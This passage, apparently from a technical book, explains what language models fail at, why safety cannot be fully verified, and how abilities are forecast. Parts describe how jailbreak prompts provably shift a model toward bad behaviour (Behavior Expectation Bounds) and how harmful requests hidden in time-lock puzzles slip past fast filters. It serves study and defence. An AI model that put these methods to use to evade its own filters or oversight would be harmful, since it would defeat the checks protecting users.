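The frequency explanation has exceptions too. A shift of 13 is by far the most common, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The journal version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), covers five models. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, though it still did better at 13 than at the shifts on either side. Gemini 1.0 decoded nothing, so its results neither support nor contradict the prediction. The likelihood of the input made little difference in most tasks, but it mattered a great deal when models had to give a public figure's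 birthday. The researchers had expected this because no one can work out a birthday from a name.

The theory also predicted what kind of wrong answers the models would give. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences, replaced one word in each with a similar but implausible one, as with "owl", and encoded the results. When decoding them, both GPT models wrote the plausible word more often than the correct one. With a shift of 10, which GPT-4 could barely decode, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

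### The same test on a reasoning model

OpenAI trained its o1 model by reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought before answering. If GPT-4's errors came only from having to answer immediately, o1 should have avoided them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy still depended on how likely the correct answer was as a piece of text. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers, which were shuffled words, to 92 per cent for the most likely. Its accuracy on shuffled words was almost as high as GPT-4's on ordinary sentences.

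o1 scored close to 100 per cent on several of the tasks, which left little room for a difference, so the effect of how common a task is seemed at first to have disappeared. When the researchers made two of the tasks harder, o1 did better on the more common version of each. When every word in a list began with "i", it sorted the list noticeably better into alphabetical than into reverse order. With less likely sentences, it decoded a shift cipher of 13 better than one of 12. On acronyms, o1 scored 100 per cent with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters, but its chain of thought used far more tokens for the second letters. Token counts did not differ for every pair of tasks, so they sometimes indicate difficulty but are not a dependable measure of it.

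A model can make this kind of error even when it describes the correct method. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o was asked to decode the nonsense text "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It described the procedure correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe". The right answer is "rakibo zlmqwe", so GPT-4o got the second word right and turned the first into an English word. One answer proves little, but the error is of the predicted kind. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes a more direct way to look for such preferences, using coded messages that give no reason to favour any particular shift.

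### Chaining steps together

The transformer's design gives reasons to expect trouble when an answer depends on several facts in turn. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, analysed prompts that list people's mothers, then list people's professions, and finally ask for the profession of John's mother. They proved that a single attention layer can't answer every such question if

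n × log₂ n > H × (d + 1) × p

Here n is the number of entries in each list and also the number of possible answers, H is the number of attention heads, d is how many numbers each head outputs, and p is the number of bits per number. In the proof, each head compresses the whole list of professions into d + 1 numbers before the layer combines them with John's mother's name. Writing out the list takes n × log₂ n bits, so if the heads together carry fewer bits than that, two different lists will produce the same numbers, and the layer must answer wrongly for one of them.

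For a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the limit is about 14,400 entries. If the list is twice that long, the theorem implies that the layer gets at least 17 per cent of questions wrong, averaged over all possible lists. The theorem covers a single layer, but large models have dozens. Peng and colleagues suspected that the weakness carries over to these models, and offered some examples, which they call anecdotal, of models failing on much shorter lists.

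Later evidence suggests that models can handle short chains. In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that recent models could link two or three facts without writing out intermediate steps. *Think Fast* (2026), which cites his result, estimates the length of tasks that frontier models can complete without a chain of thought, measured by the time a person would need. Greenblatt's finding doesn't contradict the theorem, because the models he tested had many layers and used real-world facts learned in training instead of lists in the prompt. A closer test of the theorem would put invented facts in the prompt and lengthen the lists until accuracy fell.

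According to a summary by Peng and colleagues, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that transformers struggled to multiply numbers of several digits and to solve logic puzzles, and that failures grew quickly as tasks required more steps in sequence. Compounding errors could explain this. If a model gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time and never corrects itself, it completes 1,000 steps without error only 37 per cent of the time. If errors do compound this way, a forecaster could measure the error rate on short tasks and use it to calculate the failure rate on long ones.

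### The Apple puzzles

A year and a half after *Faith and Fate*, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size can be increased in small steps. Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing caused the most argument. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.

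The researchers ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and checked every move with a simulator. On small puzzles, models without a chain of thought did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. As they approached that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although most had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and for a puzzle called Checker Jumping didn't help.

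Errors compounding at a constant rate per move don't explain these results. Using a chain of thought, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower almost every time. If that means 97 per cent, the same error rate per move would have let it solve eight disks about 78 per cent of the time, but the solutions in its reasoning were almost all wrong at that size. The model must have made more errors per move on the bigger puzzle. It could also go wrong sooner on a harder puzzle, completing more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. A forecaster who extrapolated from the five-disk error rate would have been far too optimistic.

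The number of moves was also a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. The same model failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and got no further than the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples with more pairs are rare online, so the model may have seen few in training. The explanation for the rare ciphers was similar, but nobody counted the River Crossing examples. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that computational complexity alone isn't enough to tell which of two puzzles will be harder for a model.

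### Objections to the puzzle results

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came out the same month. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of the paper's objections is that long solutions may not fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens. At Lawsen's estimate of about 10 tokens per move, a solution for twelve disks needs about 41,000 tokens, which fits, and one for thirteen needs about 82,000, which doesn't. Eight disks need only about 2,600, so the limit can't explain a collapse at that size, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before reaching the limit.

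He argues instead that models cut their answers short, and cites one that wrote "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A grader with only an incomplete list can't distinguish this from an inability to continue. Abbreviation may explain some of the Apple failures, but it can't explain illegal moves. In a run described in *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B had to move seven disks, which takes 127 moves. It made an illegal move at step 23, made more after that, and stated after move 63 that all the disks had arrived, although 63 moves are enough for only six disks.

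Lawsen correctly objects that some of the larger River Crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the models scored zero for not solving them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a puzzle with n pairs and a boat for k people is solvable only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. Six or more pairs therefore can't cross in a boat for three, so the results for those puzzles aren't evidence about reasoning. The failure with three pairs still counts as evidence, because the boat held two people and the rule allows three pairs to cross.

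Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result is plausible because the program is a standard textbook exercise, and it fits Apple's finding that supplying the procedure didn't help. Both results suggest that the models could state the method but couldn't carry it out themselves for hundreds of moves.

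A model can also complete many more steps itself if software breaks up the work. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the model receives the current position in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and proposes only the next move and the resulting position. The software discards answers that show warning signs of error and keeps sampling until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes, then moves on to the next step. With this method, the model solved a twenty-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 steps, without an error.

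A calculation shows why voting can have such an effect. Suppose the model is right 99 per cent of the time at every step and, in the worst case, all its wrong votes agree. If the software stops at a lead of three votes, it accepts a wrong move about once in a million steps. With a lead of four, that falls to about once in 96 million. The calculation assumes that votes are independent and that the right answer is the most common one at every step. If the model usually makes the same mistake in some position, further votes make the software more likely to accept that mistake.

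In these experiments, language models solved Tower of Hanoi with more than eight disks when they could write code or when software managed the steps. The experiments don't show how many disks a 2026 model could move in one long written answer, and the point at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed is weak evidence about that.

Of the orderings researchers have tested, the one based on likely text has held up best in released models. It gave the right direction for most models and tasks, and it continued to hold from GPT-4 to o1, although the size of the gaps changed a great deal. The ordering from circuit complexity has its clearest support in the small transformers that Li and colleagues trained, which needed written steps to track five objects. In larger models, its predictions are hard to separate from the effects of familiarity, and models can still fail at tasks the theory rates as easy, such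 as undoing a shift of 2.

### Limits inferred from low scores

Many claims about what AI models can't do rest only on a low test score. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. In May 2025 the best result was 3.0 per cent, by OpenAI's o3. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 95.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, so the earlier score did not mark a limit of language models.

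The 3.0 per cent figure was an accurate measurement of o3, but it didn't show why o3 failed. The model might have had too little practice with grids, used too short a chain of thought, or lacked some ability that no amount of training could supply. Each explanation leads to a different forecast for the next model. Shojaee and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they took the shrinking chains of thought as a sign of a "fundamental scaling limitation". They had measured where accuracy collapsed but had no mechanism to explain why it collapsed there, so they had no basis for predicting which changes to the model would move that point.

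When a limit is derived from a mechanism, the mechanism gives grounds for predicting what would overcome or weaken the limit. For example, writing out intermediate steps can overcome the TC0 limit, but more training cannot. The pull towards likely text should weaken as a model gets better at a task, so o1's large gains on rare tasks are compatible with McCoy and colleagues' account. That account also correctly indicated where o1's remaining errors would be. A derivation can still mislead when the mechanism is real but too weak to matter at ordinary sizes, as may be true of Peng and colleagues' long lists.

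Knowing the mechanism can also help testers find failures that no benchmark has recorded. Before its model takes any orders, the retailer could test it on surnames and product codes that are one letter away from a common word, because the model is most likely to "correct" those.

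## Why no general procedure can certify a model on every input

Tests on surnames and product codes look for one expected kind of error. The retailer's manager would prefer a guarantee that the model will never promise a refund above 100 pounds, whatever a customer types, including jailbreaks. The ideal tool would be a verifier, a program that can take any model and any rule and always correctly determine whether the model follows the rule on every input. Researchers have proved that no such verifier can exist for programs in general, and that a verifier for many restricted kinds of model would take far too long to run. They have also argued that many models have failures that a verifier could find.

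### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program halts or runs forever. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that gives its own code to the checker and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program either way.

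In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour, meaning the output it gives for each input. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that every non-trivial property of behaviour is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every program whether the program has it. The theorem is relevant to safety rules because they are mostly about behaviour. As Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, it doesn't cover facts about a program's description, such as whether the program has at most 100 states.

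The proof shows that a safety verifier could be used to check whether programs halt. For any program M and input i, we can write a new program that responds to every customer message by first running M on i, without displaying anything, and then promising a refund of 900 pounds. If M halts on i, the new program promises every customer a forbidden refund. If M runs forever, the new program never reaches the promise, so it keeps the rule. A verifier that could tell whether the new program keeps the rule could therefore tell whether M halts on i, which no program can do for every M and i. The same proof works for other rules if we change the second step. For example, if the rule is that every customer must get a polite reply, the new program runs M on i and then replies politely, so it keeps the rule only if M halts.

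Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, applied Rice's theorem to whether an AI system does what people intend. They set aside the difficulty of stating what people want by assuming a judge program that labels each output, given its input, "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Even with a perfect judge, no verifier can decide for every AI system whether all its outputs are acceptable. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), lists Rice's theorem among several dozen such results and concludes that limits of this type rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security.

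Some individual systems can still be certified, even though no general method works for all of them. For example, we can prove that a program that answers every message with "Please hold" will never promise a refund. Melo and colleagues make the same distinction and recommend building systems from parts and operations with proven properties instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards.

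### The finite-machine objection

Turing's proof relies on unlimited memory, which a deployed model doesn't have. Its weights are fixed, it stores each number in perhaps 16 bits, and it can read only a limited number of tokens. If the software also limits the length of replies, the model always halts. In principle, the developer could then run it on every possible input and check every reply. If the model chooses tokens at random, the software could calculate the probability of each reply instead. The model's behaviour is therefore decidable, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it.

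Such a check is infeasible in practice because there are too many inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token messages. A computer that had checked a trillion trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^42. Melo and colleagues give a similar reply to the objection. A machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, so a verifier that examined them all would have to be much bigger than the machine, and checking that verifier would require an even bigger one.

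This reply is incomplete, because we can prove something about every case without trying each one. For example, we can prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even without adding up every pair. A short proof might also exist for the retailer's model, and whether we can find it is a question of how much computation verification takes, not of decidability.

Gumbau Mezquita replies differently, using a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It implies that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true of every finite structure, so no single verifier can work for all finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that any single finite system is decidable, though deciding it may take an impractical amount of computation. Developers usually want to certify one particular model, so the theorem doesn't answer the objection in their case. The theorem matters more for systems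 that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change.

Agents weaken the objection further. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) attributes the problem to the loop that connects a model to its tools. Like a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought, a model that can write to an external memory and read it back can carry out any computation. The retailer's agent, with a database and permission to run code, is in effect a general-purpose computer. Its disks are finite too, so its behaviour is still decidable in principle, but it has many more possible states. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of steps so that the agent must halt. A limit of fifty steps would make its behaviour decidable, but checking it would still be impractical.

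Proofs that a transformer can run any program by itself also assume idealised hardware. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a proof for softmax attention in which the number of bits used to store each value must grow in proportion to the simulated program's running time.

### What verification costs

To study how hard verification is, theorists use the satisfiability problem, in which they ask whether at least one input makes a yes-or-no transformer output "yes". If "yes" stands for "this message gets a forbidden refund", certifying the model means showing that no input produces a "yes".

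*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies satisfiability for encoders, transformers that read a whole input and give one answer, as a fraud filter might. The problem is undecidable for idealised encoders in which attention uses only the highest-scoring tokens and the numbers that mark positions can grow without limit. It stays undecidable at logarithmic precision, even though a single pass at that precision can solve only problems in TC0.

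A transformer can be impossible to verify even though it is too weak for long computations, because checking a record of a computation is much easier than carrying it out. The proof uses a tiling problem, in which every tile has to match its neighbours. A pattern of tiles can record each step of a program's run, and the transformer only has to check that neighbouring tiles match, which it can do in parallel. Deciding whether the transformer accepts any input is then like deciding whether a program ever halts, which no general procedure can do.

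Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that satisfiability is undecidable even for ordinary softmax transformers with only two attention layers and no information about word order. Such a transformer can multiply token counts. One layer averages over the whole text to find the share of tokens that are a's. If each b then stores this share and every other token stores zero, a second average gives the share of a's multiplied by the share of b's. With products like this, a transformer can test equations. For example, it could accept a text only if x² = 2y² + 1, where x is the number of a's and y the number of b's, so a text with three a's and two b's would pass.

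In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of this general type, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. So no algorithm can decide, for every such transformer, whether any text passes. The argument requires numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text, though according to the paper, logarithmic growth is enough for its key results.

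Limiting the input or the precision makes the problem decidable, but still hard. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that satisfiability is NP-complete when inputs have at most n tokens. A computer can quickly check a proposed input, but no known method quickly finds one in every case. If the effort is measured against the number of digits in n rather than n itself, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems where even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time.

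Fixing the number of bits used for each number also makes the problem decidable for inputs of any length, because a transformer with so few distinct numbers can't mark every position differently. But if the designer may choose any scheme for marking positions, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME. For the repeating position codes common in practice, the researchers showed only that the problem is no harder than the hardest problems in NEXPTIME.

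*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) examines two problems for transformers with unique-hard attention, where each head attends to just one token. The first is to decide whether a transformer accepts at least one input, and the second is to decide whether two transformers accept exactly the same inputs. A developer might face the second after compressing a model to make it cheaper to run. Both problems are EXPSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Under standard assumptions, any method that works in every case takes doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2^N) steps for a transformer of size N.

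The cause is how much a small transformer can express. It can be built to accept only inputs that list every binary number of a given length in order, say from 0000 to 1111, with a symbol after each that fits the symbols next to it. As the binary numbers get longer, the list grows exponentially but the transformer grows only modestly. Bergsträßer and colleagues used such lists as the memory of a simulated program to build transformers whose shortest accepted input has a doubly exponential length. Even 2^(2^10) symbols, a number with 309 digits, is far more than anyone could type or any deployed model could read, so these particular examples are not a practical threat. The theorem is mainly a warning that testing short inputs, however many, can't establish what a transformer does on every input.

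In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) study a case closer to a developer's situation, in which prompts and replies have limited length and a fast program recognises whether a reply leaks a secret. Deciding whether some prompt causes a leak is NP-complete, and certifying that none does is co-NP-complete. Anyone can confirm a leak by running the prompt that causes it, but no known kind of short proof can confirm the absence of leaks in every case, and most theorists believe that none exists. Feng and Stiller prove the hardness by turning any logical formula into a model that prints the secret only when the prompt describes a way to make the formula true. To certify that model, a verifier must show that nothing makes the formula true, which is a classic hard problem.

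Random sampling makes certification even harder. The certifier may have to show that every prompt's elicitation probability is below some threshold, and computing one such probability exactly can require summing over an enormous number of possible random draws. If a prompt's probability is known to be well above or well below the threshold, repeated sampling can determine which, but only for that prompt.

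Feng and Stiller also found a design that a computer can certify quickly. Its early layers process only short stretches of neighbouring tokens, a single attention head then combines the whole text, and the output is one of two fixed tokens. Adding a second layer that attends to the whole text can make certification co-NP-complete again. Large language models have dozens of such layers, so a developer that wanted this guarantee would have to use a much simpler model.

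Another way around these theorems is to let the verifier sometimes answer "don't know". Such a verifier is called sound but incomplete, because any certificate it issues is correct but it may fail to certify a safe model. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, improved one part of this kind of verifier. Given a range for each attention score, they calculate the worst result that softmax could produce. They proved that this always occurs when every score is at the top or bottom of its range, and that after sorting the scores, the number of combinations to check is proportional to the number of tokens. This raised the share of cases certified for small models that classify images of digits, clothes and everyday objects. Such a certificate covers a limited region of inputs, far less than every message a customer might send.

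### Why rare behaviour may be within reach of a prompt

A model that is hard to certify might still be safe. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that many models are not, because any bad behaviour that training makes rare but doesn't remove can be brought out by some prompt. They call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds. It treats the model's probability for any text as a mixture of two components:

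P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the small weight of the bad one before anyone has typed anything. A prompt changes the weights, because it may be more typical of one component than of the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component after a prompt s are

odds = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Suppose that each token of the prompt is, on average, more likely under the bad component by a factor whose natural logarithm is β. After n tokens, the logarithm of the odds is then

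log odds = log(α / (1 − α)) + β × n

β is measured in nats, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If each token supplies 0.1 nats, the odds rise by about 10.5 per cent with each token. With an initial weight of one in a million, the odds are even after about 138 tokens, since the natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8.

| Length of prompt in tokens | Weight of the bad component |
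|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 50 | 0.015% |
| 100 | 2.2% |
| 138 | 50% |
| 200 | 99.8% |

Making a behaviour rarer therefore offers limited protection. With these illustrative numbers, if further training cut the initial weight a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the prompt would need only 69 more tokens to reach even odds.

In the theorem itself, Wolf and colleagues count sentences rather than tokens and score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. They assume that the bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ. They then prove that a prompt exists after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε, for any small margin ε, and that this prompt needs no more than

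(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. Common defences lengthen the prompt without ruling it out. With fixed instructions at the start of a conversation, the required length grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component, so the user has to supply more text in total. If software generates k replies and shows only the best, the required length grows by log k divided by β. For the numbers in the table, choosing the best of 100 replies would add 46 tokens.

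Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on a chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They trained a copy of the model to show the unwanted behaviour and used it as a stand-in for the bad component. They estimated β at about 20 nats per sentence in one case, and the bad component's initial weight at between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. The theory predicted that the model would switch to the unwanted behaviour after about three sentences, close to what they observed. For a version without safety training, β was about a fifth as large. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

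The formula for the odds holds however one divides the model's probabilities into two parts, so the theorem's conclusion depends heavily on what it assumes about those parts. One assumption is that the bad component behaves badly after every possible prompt. A component that imitates rude salespeople might become polite after an apology, which would violate this assumption. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract the true components from a model, so they used a stand-in in their experiment. The experiment therefore shows that one model can behave as the theory predicts, but not that the model contains such a component.

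Another assumption is that the prompt keeps supplying evidence. Suppose that the first token supplies 0.1 nats, as before, but the amount per token halves every 50 tokens. Even an endless prompt would then supply only about 7.3 nats in total, and the odds of the bad component would never exceed about 1 in 700. Wolf and colleagues show that a version of their theorem still holds if the evidence declines slowly enough, as a power of the prompt's length. Researchers would have to measure how fast it declines in a given model.

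The theorem also doesn't cover a behaviour whose weight is exactly zero. A behaviour can have zero weight even though softmax gives every possible token some probability, because a tiny chance of each bad sentence isn't the same as a component that keeps producing them. Limiting prompt length can also help, though with the numbers in the table the limit would have to be shorter than many ordinary complaints.

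### Filters outside the model

If the model can't be certified, the retailer could put a filter between the model and its customers. This works perfectly for some rules. A few lines of ordinary code can read the amount in each refund request and reject anything above 100 pounds, whatever the model or the customer has written. Melo and colleagues describe the general form, in which software substitutes a harmless output for every output the judge rejects.

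*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that, for a model that can produce any text, a filter that blocks all forbidden outputs and nothing else exists if and only if the rule is decidable. "No refund above 100 pounds" is decidable, but "Never send a customer a program that would run forever" is not, because Turing proved that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will run forever. A filter for an undecidable rule can still block every forbidden output, but only by also blocking infinitely many permitted ones.

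A rule can also be decidable but too slow to check. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter can recognise all harmful prompts. The main proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve, however many computers work on them. In one well-known design, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Each squaring needs the previous result, but the puzzle's maker knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

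In the proof, a harmless-looking prompt contains a harmful request locked inside such a puzzle. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve it in time or distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. This setup resembles the common practice of putting a small, fast filter in front of a large model. The proof doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but such a filter would need about as much computation and would raise the same doubts about its safety. Ball and colleagues also have versions of the proof that cover slower filters, but in those the model has a cryptographic key and in effect helps the attacker.

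A similar proof limits filters on outputs, even those allowed more computing time than the model. It applies only to harms that are hard to recognise from the output, such as the consequences of a complicated business plan, so it doesn't affect the retailer's refund check.

Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters alone can't make AI safe. They concede that the models in their proofs are contrived, but point out that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once looked artificial, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. That theft is a reason not to rely on a filter just because no one has beaten it yet. But it doesn't show that an ordinarily trained model would solve hidden puzzles, and their theorem gives no estimate of how many harmful prompts a real filter would miss.

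### Where the failures are and how common they are

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses several of these theorems to argue against general guarantees, but notes that they are worst-case results and that particular systems or rules may still be easy to verify. Most of the theorems are proved by deliberately constructing a difficult model from a halting problem, a logical formula or a puzzle. Wolf and colleagues' theorem is closer to ordinary models, but it depends on components that no one has isolated.

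A proof that a failure exists also doesn't show how often it occurs. A model that promises a forbidden refund fails certification whether it does so in reply to one message in 50 or one in 10^50.

Feng and Stiller measured how much a limited search can miss. They planted secrets in models through extra training and tested each secret against all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set. In 30 cases, at least one prompt revealed the secret. An auditor who tried only 256 randomly chosen prompts from the set would on average have found no leak in 41 per cent of those cases. Processing prompts in batches instead of one at a time also changed the verdict in one of 48 cases, so even a complete check applies only to the conditions in which it was run.

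The chance of missing a leak depends mostly on how many prompts cause it. If only one of the 4,096 does, a random audit of 256 misses that prompt 94 per cent of the time. If ten do, the audit misses all of them about 52 per cent of the time, and if a hundred do, it misses them all well under 1 per cent of the time.

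## Forecasting a model's abilities from smaller models

Developers can forecast how well a model will do on average before it exists, even if they can't certify its behaviour on every input. Because training a large model is too expensive to repeat many times, they train a series of small models by the same method and look for a pattern that should continue in larger models.

### From computing power to a test score

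The most regular pattern is in the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Developers average this over a large sample of text. A formula that relates a model's loss or ability to its size, data or computing power is called a scaling law. For GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company used

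L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss and C is the amount of computation used in training. Researchers usually estimate C as six arithmetic operations per weight per training token. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, since no model can predict every next word.

Suppose a developer trains three small models with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computing power, and their losses are 3.3, 2.5 and 2.1. These losses are 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 above 1.7, so each hundredfold increase in computing power halves the distance to 1.7. The fitted law is loss = 1.6 × C^(−0.15) + 1.7, where C is the number of units of computing power. For a model trained with a million units, it gives a loss of 1.9.

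The retailer has no use for a loss, so the developer needs a second formula to convert it into a test score. The usual choice, described in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), is an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

score = g + h / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

Here g is the score from guessing, g + h is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply the score changes with loss. The table applies two such curves to an invented test with four answers per question, where guessing scores 25 per cent and the highest possible score is 95 per cent.

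| Computing power | Loss | Score on a steep curve (k = 10) | Score on a gentler curve (k = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 25% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 44% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.9 | 76% | 63% |

The curves differ by two points for the second model, which is within chance variation on a test of 500 questions. The developer therefore can't tell which curve is right, and the forecasts for the large model are 13 points apart even though both use the same loss.

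### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code. It based the forecast on smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used no partial results from the GPT-4 run. OpenAI reports that the forecast was highly accurate.

It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The scaling law for this test was

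−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. Taking logarithms makes early progress visible. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and one that solves it once in 100 will both usually fail on a single attempt, but their logarithms are clearly different. The method does need at least one success, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts.

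OpenAI registered these forecasts before training finished. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reports that forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast, and OpenAI gives no reason for this. The forecasts also left out the hardest problems, which a safety team might care about most because a dangerous ability may be one that no small model has yet shown.

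### Abilities that appear suddenly

Some abilities seem absent in small models and then appear abruptly above a certain size or amount of computing power. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls these emergent abilities. In an example from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), models seemed unable to do modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders, as on a clock) until training used about 10²² operations, when accuracy suddenly began to rise. A forecaster who extended the flat trend from the smaller models would not have predicted this rise.

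Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that sudden jumps in ability between smaller and larger models may come from how researchers score answers. Many tests use exact match, which gives no credit unless the whole answer is right. Suppose the right answer is 20 tokens long, and each tenfold increase in computing power halves the share of tokens a model gets wrong. If errors are independent and that share falls from 20% to 10% to 5%, the exact-match score rises from about 1% to 12% to 36%.

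| Computing power | Tokens right | Whole 20-token answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 60% |

If errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 tokens right is the per-token accuracy raised to the 20th power. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would score zero and the second about one, so exact match would show almost no progress between them. A developer who tracked per-token accuracy would see steady improvement and could use it to forecast the later jump in exact-match score. That jump would still matter in practice. For example, a customer can't use a 20-token returns code with one token wrong.

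How a task is scored doesn't explain every jump in performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews work in which researchers found sharp transitions in continuous measures too, including the loss on single examples and models' internal representations during training.

Some sudden gains in ability can be predicted from earlier changes inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examines 30 small transformers with identical settings that learned to continue repeated patterns at different times. Before a model could do this, one of its attention heads learned to attend to the previous token. The models developed this head in almost exactly the same order as they gained the ability, which typically came 975 training steps later, or about 15 per cent of training. But in an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons,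 the same sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs that couldn't develop the ability. The method also requires researchers to know which internal change precedes an ability, which they rarely do for large models.

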